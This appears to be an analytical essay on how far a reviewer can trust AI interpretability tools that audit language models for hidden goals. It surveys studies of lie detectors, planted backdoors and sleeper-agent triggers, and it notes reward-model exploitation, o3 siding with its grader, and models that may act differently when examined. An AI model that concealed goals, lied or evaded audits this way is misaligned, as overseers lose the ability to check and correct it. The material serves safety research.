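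The detectors did well when a model lied because its instructions told it to, but most of them did badly when it had learned to lie in training. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A well-known probe from Apollo Research, which looks for a pattern of deception in a model's activations, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A detector that asks 50 unrelated questions after a suspected lie fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Only an AI judge that read the model's reasoning still did well, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

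The Apollo probe performed somewhat better than 0.52 suggests. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, was 0.75. The probe often gave lies higher scores than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text was wrong for these models. An earlier threshold problem had affected the probe's best-known result. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code behind that result, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from 96 to 73 per cent.

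They also asked the models directly. The standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, in which nobody had planted a goal, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a *secret* objective. A version with a planted objective gave the same two answers, so neither question distinguished the two models.

The same standard model also claimed to have AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers to questions about them. The two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time, so false confession is not common to all language models. But AuditBench's main results all come from this version of Llama. Its designers took early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their hidden behaviours, and the false confessions make that inference look weaker.

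Calling these confessions false assumes that the ordinary model has no hidden goal. That assumption probably holds for most of the four questions. But one asked whether the model aimed at whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and reinforcement learning can produce something close to that goal, as OpenAI's o3 shows. The model's erratic answers are not evidence that it has such a goal, but they do show that false alarms are harder to measure than they seem. Measuring them requires models without hidden goals, and although researchers can plant a goal and know it is there, they have no way to certify that a model has none.

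### Whether reading internals improves the verdict

Activation oracles report in English on what is happening inside another model, so they come closest to the interpreter a company might offer a reviewer. In AuditBench, they were one of the two best internal tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that methods that put activations into words mainly show what information can be decoded from the activations, not whether the model uses it.

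Another difficulty is that an oracle is itself a trained network. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained oracles further on the activations of models hiding a secret word, and the oracles developed blind spots for particular concepts. When such an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the reviewer can't tell whether the model lacks it or the oracle has learned to leave it out.

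Some results are much more favourable to methods that use a model's internal activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a mention of the year 2024. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it answered yes or no to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used the difference between the activations for the two answers as a detector. This detector separated inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and others showed in 2025 that an agent comparing a model's activations before and after a round of training could identify what the training was about much better than agents that only used prompts.

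In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared library of features on four models from different companies, then measured how much of a fifth model's activity it could account for. They built a separate library for the remaining activity. To test the method, they planted each of three objectives in two models. The objectives included promoting a fictional brand of dessert and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the separate library matched the planted objective, and turning that feature off stopped the behaviour completely. Two standard methods, which Wu and Che tried on one of the models, failed to find the objective.

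This result is impressive, but Wu and Che did not report whether an agent could have found the objectives just by talking to the models. At least one objective, advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster, was not subtle. The method may also suit planted goals better than natural ones, because it looks for what is *unusual* about a model compared with others. If ordinary training tends to produce the same unwanted goal in every company's models, the shared library will contain that goal too, and the method will miss it.

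Wu and Che also tried the method on an unaltered Qwen model, where nobody knew the answer in advance. The leftover features included some about restricting the media during unrest and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Strengthening them changed how the model wrote about such subjects but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Reading internals is probably most useful when, as here, it produces a specific claim that someone can then test through the model's behaviour. But Wu and Che note that the finding is relative to the four models they compared Qwen with.

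All of these successes depended on having something to compare the model with, such as an earlier version of it, a panel of other models or inputs known to contain the trigger. The reviewer should therefore ask the company for earlier versions of the model, which it has even if outsiders don't. Comparing the versions still won't reveal any goal that the earlier one already had.

### The way of planting changes the result

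How easy a planted behaviour is to read depends heavily on how researchers trained it into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two very small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed a given quirk about equally often, so any difference in how easy the models were to read was unlikely to be due to the strength of the behaviour.

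Large differences remained. The most realistic way to plant a quirk was to rewrite part of the model's original training data, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret.

Copying a quirk into another model made it even harder to find. The researchers had a model with a quirk generate conversations, then trained a fresh model of a different type on them. An agent using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 per cent of the time in the copies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to find partly because the original training data are written in an unnatural style, which the copies never encounter.

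These differences were not just luck, since the scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the cake-baking experiment with the training data in a different order. But the results followed no pattern that anyone could correct for, because the ranking of training methods varied with the quirk, the model and the tool. Minder and colleagues had recommended diluting the training data with unrelated text to make the test harder. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

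Planting a goal can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their reasoning no longer looked like the original model's. Some couldn't give a reason for a decision because they had learned to answer only yes or no. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Pando's poor result for the logit lens may therefore partly reflect damaged models, although the evidence is only a correlation.

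The evidence doesn't show that planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, so success rates on planted goals may not even be an upper limit on success rates for natural ones. The narrow training used to plant a goal leaves traces that help an interpreter, but it also damages the model in ways that can hide what the interpreter would otherwise find.

Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, then examined them with a tool that reads internals. Among models that gave Asian patients lower doses, the tool found more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models that over-diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, it found less of the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. All three tools the team tried helped an agent find the racial bias, including steering towards honesty, which had done badly in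 AuditBench. But steering made the agent worse at finding a bias about patients' age.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Nobody has been able to check directly whether planted goals resemble natural ones in the properties an interpreter responds to, because that would require a collection of models known to have acquired hidden goals in ordinary training. The closest available case may be o3's increasing tendency to side with its grader, which nobody planted. It developed over a long course of reinforcement learning on many different tasks, rather than from a few thousand examples of the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

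Marks and colleagues' model is closer to a natural case than most models with planted goals. They trained it to exploit particular mistakes made by reward models, and it went on to exploit others it hadn't been trained on. A goal should carry over to new situations in this way. Pando's rules and the fondness for submarines are much closer to fixed responses. An interpreter could be good at finding such responses and still miss a goal that produces different behavior in each situation.

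Cooney and colleagues point out that before a model can be used to test lie detection, someone has to show that it really has the belief it denies, which is already a kind of lie detection. The test cases will therefore always be ones that some method could detect. Planted goals are a little easier to verify, because whoever plants one knows which situations should bring it out and can check that they do. No one has this knowledge about a natural goal. A capable model may also behave differently when someone is examining it, which would make a natural goal even harder to bring out.

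Sheshadri and colleagues, like Szablewski and colleagues, recommend testing interpreters on models made in many different ways. The reviewer should insist on this. In AuditBench, average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and a company that reported only the first figure would badly mislead her. She might reasonably take the lowest figure as her guide, though it covers only the ways of planting a goal that somebody had thought to try, and success could be lower on others.

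## What a success rate says about the single finding under review

A success rate summarizes many verdicts about many models, so a reviewer who wants to apply it to one verdict about one model has to decide which past cases to count. The success rates in AuditBench varied with how researchers had trained the target models, and the model under review did not go through any of those kinds of training.

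Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, explain it with an example. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. Process reliabilism implies that her belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But the actual process, from the light entering her eyes to the belief, was a chain of events that happened only once. Only a *type* of process has a success rate, and this chain belongs to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type sounds very unreliable, but it fits because a window pane is solid. Until reliabilists can say which type counts, their theory implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified.

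### One verdict, four success rates

The same thing happens with an AI interpreter. Suppose a company tests one on 200 models, half of which have planted goals. Of the 200, 40 belong to the same family as the model under review. The figures below are invented.

| Verdicts counted | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Only reports of "no hidden goal" | 108 | 96 | 89% |
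| Only audits of the target's family | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Only reports of "no hidden goal" in that family | 28 | 19 | 68% |

A report that the target has no hidden goal belongs to all four classes, so the company can truthfully quote 92 per cent and a critic can truthfully quote 68. Someone could also define a class so narrowly that it contained only this report. The success rate for that class would be 100 per cent if the report was true and 0 if it was false, so nobody could know the rate without already knowing whether the report was true. Feldman called this the single-case problem. But a class that is too broad gives the same rating to findings that plainly deserve different ones.

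### Attempts to choose the right class

Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule for choosing a class, one that fits our considered judgments about which beliefs are justified and doesn't tacitly rely on another theory, such as one about good evidence. Choosing a class case by case doesn't meet this demand. They compare it to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and deciding which type that was after the race. A company that chose its reference class after seeing the test results would be doing much the same thing.

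One proposal is to use the class that ordinary people would name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Eleanor Rosch in which people naming a pictured object nearly always chose the same middle-level word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Erik Olsson suggests that people also agree on how to describe the ways beliefs are formed, and Martin Jönsson found some support for this when he showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions. But most people would probably say that the reviewer formed her belief by reading the interpreter's report, and the success rate for that class is the company's figure of 92 per cent. Everyday categories are often too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can tell you that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

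Other philosophers look to psychology. Lyons would classify a belief by the exact mental procedure that produced it and any conditions, such as lighting, that affect how the procedure runs. This rules out arbitrary classes, such as beliefs formed while wearing green socks, but it doesn't help the reviewer much, because she may go through the same mental steps whichever family of models the report is about.

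Another problem with very narrow psychological types is that they can be perfectly reliable even when the reasoning is nonsense. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones sees an elm leaf, counts the notches along its edge, divides by six and gets nine. He believes nine is the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the leaf is from an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, then going from that sight to the belief "elm" always gives the right answer.

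James Beebe proposes a more systematic method. He starts with all the beliefs that the same information-processing procedure produces, and divides them by any feature that affects the success rate until no further division makes a difference. He then uses the class that contains the belief in question. In the example, this would rightly separate the target's family from the rest.

However, Dutant and Olsson (2013) prove in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that the rule never stops at a class containing both true and false beliefs. Such a class can always be divided by whether each belief is true, which gives one group a success rate of 100 per cent and the other a rate of 0. If the rule stops at any class, that class therefore contains only true beliefs or only false ones, so every true belief counts as reliably formed, including lucky guesses.

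Beebe could forbid divisions that refer to whether the belief is true, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon did in dealing with a similar problem about probability. Dutant and Olsson reply with a version of Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is usually right near maple trees, and "near maple trees" doesn't mention the truth of her belief, so she may count as reliable under the amended rule when she happens to be standing near one, even though her method is bad. An interpreter that always reported "no hidden goal" could likewise count as reliable when applied to a family of models that happened to have none.

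Goldman doubts that anyone needs to name the exact type. His example is Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it. This seems right as long as she keeps shooting from the same place. If she moves back to the halfway line, Henry has to decide whether her earlier shots are any evidence of how well she will shoot from there. A reviewer with a new model has to make the same kind of decision about earlier results.

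The most useful proposal for her comes from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who was writing about AI systems. He argues that reliability should be measured over a limited range of cases similar to the actual one. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the range must be large enough to show that the system's success is no accident. Buijsman gives the example of software that identified gender from photographs. It was right about roughly 99 per cent of white men but only 65 per cent of the group it handled worst. He thinks we can be justified in believing its output about a white man, even though it is much less reliable across all the faces it is used on.

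Buijsman would also limit the range to similar *contents*. For a report of "no hidden goal", we would count only the cases where the interpreter gave this report or should have given it. In the invented example, these are the bottom row of the table plus one false alarm in the same family. The interpreter was correct in 19 of these 29 cases, or 66 per cent.

This instruction is sensible, but it depends on what "similar" means. Researchers can measure the distance between two photographs in several ways, though none is perfect, but they have no agreed way to measure the distance between two language models. Szablewski and colleagues found that even models of the same type can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. The models need to be similar in whatever the interpreter responds to, and its developers may not know what that is.

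A narrower range of models also leaves less evidence. With 184 correct verdicts out of 200, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 87 to 95 per cent. With 19 out of 28, it is about 49 to 82 per cent. The reviewer has to choose between a precise estimate from models that may be unlike hers and an imprecise one from models that are probably more like hers.

None of these proposals gives reliabilists the general rule that Conee and Feldman asked for, though their verdict that the prospects are "worse than bleak" seems too harsh after Buijsman's work. A reviewer can manage without the rule. She can ask which features are known to change an interpreter's success rate, such as the model's family or the way a goal was planted, and find the rate for each class her case belongs to. If the rates differ, she should use the lowest unless there is a reason not to. Conee and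 Feldman could fairly object that this is a policy for handling evidence rather than a theory of justification. Computational reliabilism still requires the interpreter to be reliable but doesn't specify over which cases.

Engineers usually avoid the problem by fixing the class in advance. They specify the conditions in which a product has to work and how often each kind of demand will arise, then measure failures under those conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this method doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because they have no fixed distribution of demands over which to average failures. The same is true of an interpreter that audits whatever model a company builds next.

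### What a test guarantees

Suppose the reviewer has settled on a class. Grote and colleagues set out what a test on a sample from it can establish. If developers draw the test cases at random from some population, the success rate in the test is an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy on future cases from the same population. Standard results also limit how far the two are likely to differ. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the chance of a difference of at least ε, in a test of n independent cases, at no more than

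2 · exp(−2nε²).

With 200 randomly drawn cases, the chance that the measured success rate differs from the true rate by ten percentage points or more is under 4 per cent. That probability describes the sampling procedure before anyone draws the sample. The 200 cases actually drawn may still be unrepresentative, and no one could tell from the result.

The guarantee also requires that nobody used the test cases to develop the system. If a company tests its interpreter, improves it and tests it again on the same 200 models, the score will tend to be too high. Grote and colleagues say that, strictly, a test set can be used only once. They also ask whether anyone can still test a large language model on unseen data when its training data may include most of the internet. An interpreter built on such a model may have been trained on published descriptions of the goals that researchers plant.

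The guarantee no longer holds at all if the cases in use come from a different population than the test cases did. Grote and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The world can change, as when Covid-19 mutated and some of its early symptoms stopped being useful for diagnosis. A system can also rely on a shortcut that works only in the test, as the Covid detector did.

Sometimes a system changes the cases it assesses, an effect called performativity. This could easily happen with an interpreter. If companies can release only the models it clears, they will keep adjusting flagged models until they pass. Some adjustments will remove a hidden goal, while others may remove only whatever the interpreter was detecting. The models that reach the reviewer will then be harder for the interpreter to read than those in the original test, even if nobody intended to evade it.

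### From a success rate to a probability

Even a perfectly representative test doesn't directly give the probability that a particular verdict is true, because that probability also depends on how common hidden goals are. Nobody knows how common they are, but suppose for illustration that 2 per cent of models like the target have one, and that the interpreter detects 85 per cent of those and falsely flags 5 per cent of the rest.

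Out of 10,000 such models, 200 have a hidden goal and 9,800 don't. The interpreter flags 170 of the first group and 490 of the second, so 170 of its 660 alarms are correct. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 2 per cent to about 26 per cent. The interpreter clears 30 models that have a hidden goal and 9,310 that don't, so after a clean report the probability is 30 out of 9,340, or about 0.3 per cent.

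This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If g is the share of models with a hidden goal, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean report is

g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)(1 − f)].

Suppose the company measured the 85 per cent on planted goals, and the interpreter detects only 20 per cent of the goals that arise naturally in training. It then misses 160 of the 200 models instead of 30. After a clean report, the probability that the model has such a goal is 160 out of 9,470, or about 1.7 per cent, hardly lower than the 2 per cent the reviewer started with.

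This difference barely changes the overall success rate. The next table compares both versions of the interpreter with a useless one that clears every model.

| | Detects 85% of hidden goals | Detects 20% | Clears every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of all verdicts | 94.8% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Correct alarms, out of all alarms | 25.8% | 7.5% | no alarms |
| Correct clean reports, out of all clean reports | 99.7% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
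| Models with a hidden goal that it flags | 85% | 20% | 0% |
| Models without one that it clears | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The useless interpreter has the best overall score, and 98 per cent of its clean reports are correct. A company could truthfully advertise either figure.

In *Dimensional Reliabilism*, Palermos (2023) argues that philosophers have overlooked such differences by defining reliability simply as producing many more true beliefs than false ones. He shows that this definition can mean any of the last four rows, which statisticians call precision, negative predictive value, recall and specificity. Which one matters depends on what a person wants to know. An art collector who wants to avoid buying a fake Picasso needs precision, so that a painting she identifies as a Picasso really is one. If she wants to buy every Picasso, she also needs recall, or she will miss some.

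The third row gives the share of clean reports that are correct. This share is high for all three interpreters, mainly because hidden goals are rare in the example, so it doesn't show a reviewer how much a clean report adds to what she already believed. For that she needs the last two rows. A clean report multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is about 0.16 for the better interpreter and about 0.84 for the worse one.

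The false-alarm rate matters less to her. If it were 50 per cent instead of 5, a clean report from the better interpreter would still leave a 0.6 per cent probability of a hidden goal, though an alarm would be weak evidence of one. The starting figure, the share of models with hidden goals, matters much more. If it were 20 per cent, a clean report would leave a probability of about 4 per cent with the better interpreter and 17 per cent with the worse one. To choose a starting figure, she has to decide which models the target resembles, so the generality problem arises again.

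### What a clean record proves

A company might offer a perfect record in place of a detection rate. Suppose its interpreter has examined 60 models with planted goals and found every goal. If it missed 5 per cent of such goals, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 4.9 per cent, the value of m for which (1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05.

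The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose, however, that the 60 models have only ten kinds of goal, with six models for each, and that an interpreter that can find one goal of a kind will nearly always find the other five. The company then has closer to ten independent trials than 60. If each kind counts once, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. The same applies to AuditBench, which has 56 target models but only 14 hidden behaviours. A perfect score on it would give a bound of about 5 per cent if each model counted separately, but about 19 per cent if each behaviour counted once.

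Even 26 per cent may be too optimistic, because the calculation also assumes that the ten kinds are a random sample of all the kinds that occur. But researchers plant the goals they have thought of, and no number of successes on those goals can put an upper limit on how often an interpreter misses the others.

*Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) proposes that a claim lacks warrant if people have done little or nothing to find its flaws. Fifty more models with a familiar kind of goal would lengthen the company's record but would hardly test the claim that the interpreter can find hidden goals in general. One new kind of goal, chosen by someone who expected the interpreter to miss it, would test that claim much better.

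A record on real models is even weaker evidence. Suppose the interpreter has cleared 60 commercial models and none has caused trouble. If 2 per cent of models have hidden goals, there is about a 30 per cent chance that none of the 60 had one (0.98⁶⁰), in which case the useless interpreter would have been right every time. If one did have a hidden goal, it may not have caused trouble that anyone noticed.

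### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that wrong verdicts should not all count the same, as they have so far. An expert who is nearly always right may still make an error so bad that we doubt whether she knows her subject at all, and he thought the same was true of algorithms. He called such errors statistically insignificant but serious. They are too rare to change the success rate, but he held that after even one, we can no longer treat the algorithm as a source of knowledge.

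Durán illustrates the point with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. A number representing its horizontal velocity was too large for the space its guidance software had for storing it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

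The problem may be especially common with AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that average accuracy doesn't capture this. Similarly, only 30 of the interpreter's 10,000 verdicts in the example miss a goal, but these are the errors the reviewer most wants to avoid.

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem, but he denies that a single serious error should always make us give up on an algorithm. He first asks whether the error was a fluke, such as a one-off hardware fault. If people run the algorithm again under similar conditions and get the same error, it is almost certainly systematic. If the error does not recur, they may have been unlucky and can go on treating the algorithm as reliable.

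For systematic errors, his response depends on what went wrong with the reasons for thinking the algorithm reliable:

- If those reasons held only in certain conditions, people should *suspend* their reliance until the conditions return or someone fixes the algorithm. We do this with our own eyes when we stop trusting them in fog.
- If the reasons were bad ones and better ones are available, people should *revise* their assessment. Someone who judged a crime-prediction system by how well it measured faces should switch to standards based on what is known about the causes of crime.
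- If something was missing, the relevant experts can debate the case and may *override* the earlier assessment. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug-seeker because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Doctors could have discovered this by checking her medical history.

The defence succeeds against the claim that one serious error is always enough, since an algorithm can fail in one kind of case and remain reliable in others. Durán could have gone further, because several of his examples aren't rare errors once we choose the right reference class. The guidance software had an excellent record on Ariane 4 but would presumably have failed on every normal Ariane 5 flight. NarxCare may often be wrong about people whose pets take controlled drugs. In such cases, a reliabilist can say that the algorithm was never reliable for that kind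 of case and that people were using the wrong success rate.

None of this helps until somebody notices the error, and the reviewer has no record of the model's goals to check the verdict against. If she runs the interpreter again on the same model and gets another clean report, she can't tell whether it has repeated a correct verdict or a serious error. Rerunning can also make a systematic weakness look like bad luck, because an interpreter whose reports vary might miss a certain goal in four runs out of five and then find it on the rerun.

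Durán says that the conditions in his defence probably won't cover every case, and he accepts in a footnote that people can't always run an algorithm again, as with a rocket. He leaves it to the relevant community to recognise which errors are serious, since Humphreys gave no test for this.

Humphreys seems to have confused two effects of a serious error. First, a bizarre mistake can be evidence that an instrument isn't responding to what people thought it was, in which case they should lower their estimate of its reliability, perhaps by a great deal. A reliabilist can accept this without changing her theory. Second, a serious error does harm. The harm has no bearing on whether the next verdict is true, but it affects how sure people should be before they act on a verdict.

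### How sure the reviewer has to be

Schmidt and Blatt hold that the required reliability rises with the moral stakes, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let q be the probability that the model has a hidden goal despite the clean report. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly accepting the report, and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it, for example by keeping a useful model from people who need it. Accepting has an expected cost of q × C1, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C2. Accepting is better when the first is smaller, which is when

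q < C2 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongly accepting the report would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it is justified only when the chance that it is wrong is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the chance must be below about 0.1 per cent.

With a detection rate of 85 per cent, q is about 0.3 per cent after a clean report, and the reviewer should accept the model when the ratio is 100 to 1 but not when it is 1,000 to 1. With a detection rate of 20 per cent, q is about 1.7 per cent and she should reject the model at both ratios. With no audit, she could accept the model at any ratio below 49 to 1. A clean report from the worse interpreter raises this limit to about 58 to 1, and one from the better interpreter raises it to about 310 to 1.

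She probably doesn't know which detection rate applies. If she considers the two equally likely, she should average the miss rates of 15 and 80 per cent, which gives 47.5 per cent and a q of 1.01 per cent. That is just above the threshold of 0.99 per cent for a ratio of 100 to 1. Her decision therefore depends on how well results for planted goals carry over to natural ones, which is what researchers have been least able to measure.

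The formula also gives the detection rate an interpreter would need. If hidden goals and false alarms are as common as in the example, the rate must be above about 53 per cent when the ratio is 100 to 1, and above about 95 per cent when it is 1,000 to 1. The perfect record on 60 models is not quite enough for the 1,000 to 1 case, because if the true miss rate were as high as its bound of 4.9 per cent, q would be slightly over 0.1 per cent. A perfect record on 63 models would be enough, but if each kind of goal counts only once, those models would need to have 63 different kinds of goal.

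C1 is hard to estimate because the harm depends on the hidden goal and on what the model can do. But a safeguard such as human approval of large orders can reduce C1, even if nobody learns more about the model. Cutting C1 from 1,000 to 100 times C2 would raise the threshold from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the better interpreter's clean report would then be good enough.

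## What each view tells a reviewer facing an AI-generated claim about a model's goals

An AI interpreter will usually report more than "no hidden goal". Suppose an interpreter returns the report below about a purchasing assistant that a company has built. The report and the supplier it names, Norwick, are invented.

> **Invented report on the target model**
>
> 1. The model aims to increase Norwick's sales.
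> 2. It has no other hidden goal.
> 3. Feature 4,417 carries the Norwick goal.
> 4. When someone asks the model to write a tender for office chairs, it will include requirements that only Norwick can meet. Our tests contained no tenders.

A tender is an invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract, and a feature is a recurring pattern in the network's activations. The company will presumably try to remove the Norwick goal through training before release, so it most needs the reviewer to believe that the model has no other hidden goal.

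### What would make each claim true

The model aims to increase Norwick's sales if it steers towards that outcome across varied situations, and the reviewer can test a sample of those situations. She can ask it to choose between two suppliers of the same chair, with Norwick clearly more expensive, and then try contracts, complaints and product reviews. Each time the model favours Norwick against the buyer's interests, the claim gains some support. If it does so in only one kind of document, it may have a habit rather than a goal.

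One well-documented counterexample would refute the claim that the model has no other hidden goal, but no finite set of tests could establish it.

The claim about feature 4,417 is causal, so the usual test is to turn the feature off and see whether the favouritism stops. But the feature might only represent the name "Norwick", and a model that no longer recognised the name would stop favouring the company too. The reviewer should also ask the model, with the feature off, what Norwick sells. If it still answers correctly but no longer favours Norwick, the claim looks much stronger. If the favouritism continues, the claim may be false, or the model may have another mechanism that produces the same behaviour.

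It may not even be clear which feature the claim is about. Barez and colleagues warn that one feature of a sparse autoencoder can split into several, and that the features can change when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Another equally good way of dividing up the network's activity might contain nothing that corresponds to feature 4,417.

A reviewer can test the prediction about tenders without a theory of goals, by asking the target model for some tenders and reading them. She needs to compare them with an ordinary model's tenders, because odd requirements can appear for innocent reasons. Suppose an ordinary model adds a requirement only Norwick can meet to one tender in 20. The chance that it would do so in at least eight of ten independent tenders is less than two in a billion, so if the target does it eight times, luck isn't a serious explanation. She should also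 decide beforehand what counts as such a requirement, or she may find one in any tender she reads closely enough.

### The report under the four views

The table shows the conditions under which the reviewer may believe each claim.

| Claim | Transparency view | Computational reliabilism | Entitlement view | Certificate view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours Norwick | She can see the decisions behind the finding | Such findings are usually correct, and she has reason to think so | She has no good reason to doubt it | She can reproduce the decisions |
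| It has no other hidden goal | She knows what another goal would look like and where the interpreter searched | The interpreter usually finds goals that arise in ordinary training, and she has reason to think so | She has no good reason to doubt it | None, because there is no exact statement to prove |
| Feature 4,417 carries the goal | She can see what the feature does | Tests usually bear out such claims, and she has reason to think so | She has no good reason to doubt it | She can repeat the test of turning it off |
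| It will write tenders that suit Norwick | She has tested it, or can see why it follows | Such predictions usually come true, and she has reason to think so | She has no good reason to doubt it | She has tested it |

On the transparency view, the claim about feature 4,417, if true, gives the reviewer some insight into the target, but none into how the interpreter picked that feature out of many thousands. A strict defender of the view would therefore say she shouldn't believe any of the report without checking it herself. Creel's moderate version is more useful because it lets her use the interpreter to find the right transcripts. She can then read them, see that the model recommended Norwick at a higher price, and draw the conclusion herself. But the interpreter can't direct her to transcripts that show a goal it missed.

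A computational reliabilist would ask for a separate success rate for each kind of claim, since a single score for whole reports would mix easy claims with hard ones. Predictions are the easiest to score, because an interpreter can make hundreds about one model and people can test them all. A good record would give the reviewer a reason to believe an untested prediction about a situation as unfamiliar as those already tested.

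Claims about features are much harder to calibrate. Researchers who plant a goal know what behaviour they trained, but they don't choose where in the network the goal ends up, so they can't check a claim about "feature 4,417" against a known answer. They can only count how often turning off the features an interpreter names has the expected effect.

The reviewer needs a false-alarm rate before she can believe that the model favours Norwick, and AuditBench doesn't provide one. Each AuditBench model also had only one planted behaviour, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an interpreter can find a second goal after finding the first. Radiologists have a similar problem, which they call "satisfaction of search". After finding one abnormality on a scan, they become more likely to miss another. A company that wants her to believe there is no *other* hidden goal should test its interpreter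 on models with two or three goals.

On the entitlement view, all four sentences start with the same standing, because Burge's principle applies to anything that makes sense and is presented as true. But the reasons for doubting them differ. If the company trained its interpreter only on models with planted goals, the interpreter was always rewarded for naming a goal, and it may name one whether or not the model has it. This casts doubt on the Norwick claim. The claim that there is no other goal is suspect because the company wants to sell the model and also chose the interpreter.

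The view also seems to reward ignorance. A reviewer who never asked how the company trained its interpreter would have less reason for doubt, and so could justifiably believe more of the report. Some philosophers reply that evidence a person ought to have had, but didn't, can also undermine her justification. That reply fits here, since asking about the training is part of a reviewer's job.

The company could provide something close to a certificate for the Norwick claim by handing over a list of prompts, the model's file and the settings it used. The reviewer could then run the model and confirm that it recommends Norwick's chair at £90 when another supplier offers the same chair at £60. She would be running the target itself, whose opacity does no harm here because the claim is about what it outputs. She should also compare the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents, with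 the hash of the model on sale to make sure she has checked the right model. These checks would prove that the model makes those choices, but she would still have to judge whether the choices add up to a goal.

Once the reviewer has tested the tenders, the four views agree about them. She no longer depends on the interpreter, just as Norman would no longer have depended on his clairvoyance if he had read in a newspaper that the president was in New York. The views agree only about tenders like the ones she tested.

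The views disagree in principle about the claim "no other hidden goal". A reliabilist can accept a claim that nobody will ever be able to check individually, if the process that produced it has proved reliable elsewhere. Someone who insists on a certificate can't, and a defender of the transparency view can't until researchers know what goals look like inside a network. At present the disagreement makes little practical difference, because no interpreter has the track record a reliabilist would require, and what the reviewer knows about reward-seeking defeats the entitlement to accept the claim. The disagreement would matter a great deal if an interpreter began to find goals that nobody had planted and that people later confirmed by other means.

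### Whether there is a fact for the report to get right

So far, we have assumed that the target either has the Norwick goal or doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. One way to work out what a system believes and wants is to find the beliefs and goals that best predict what it does. But several similar sets of beliefs and goals may make the same predictions in every situation we care about, and then there may be no "ground truth" about which set the system has. The paper compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation, the idea that two translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do and still differ.

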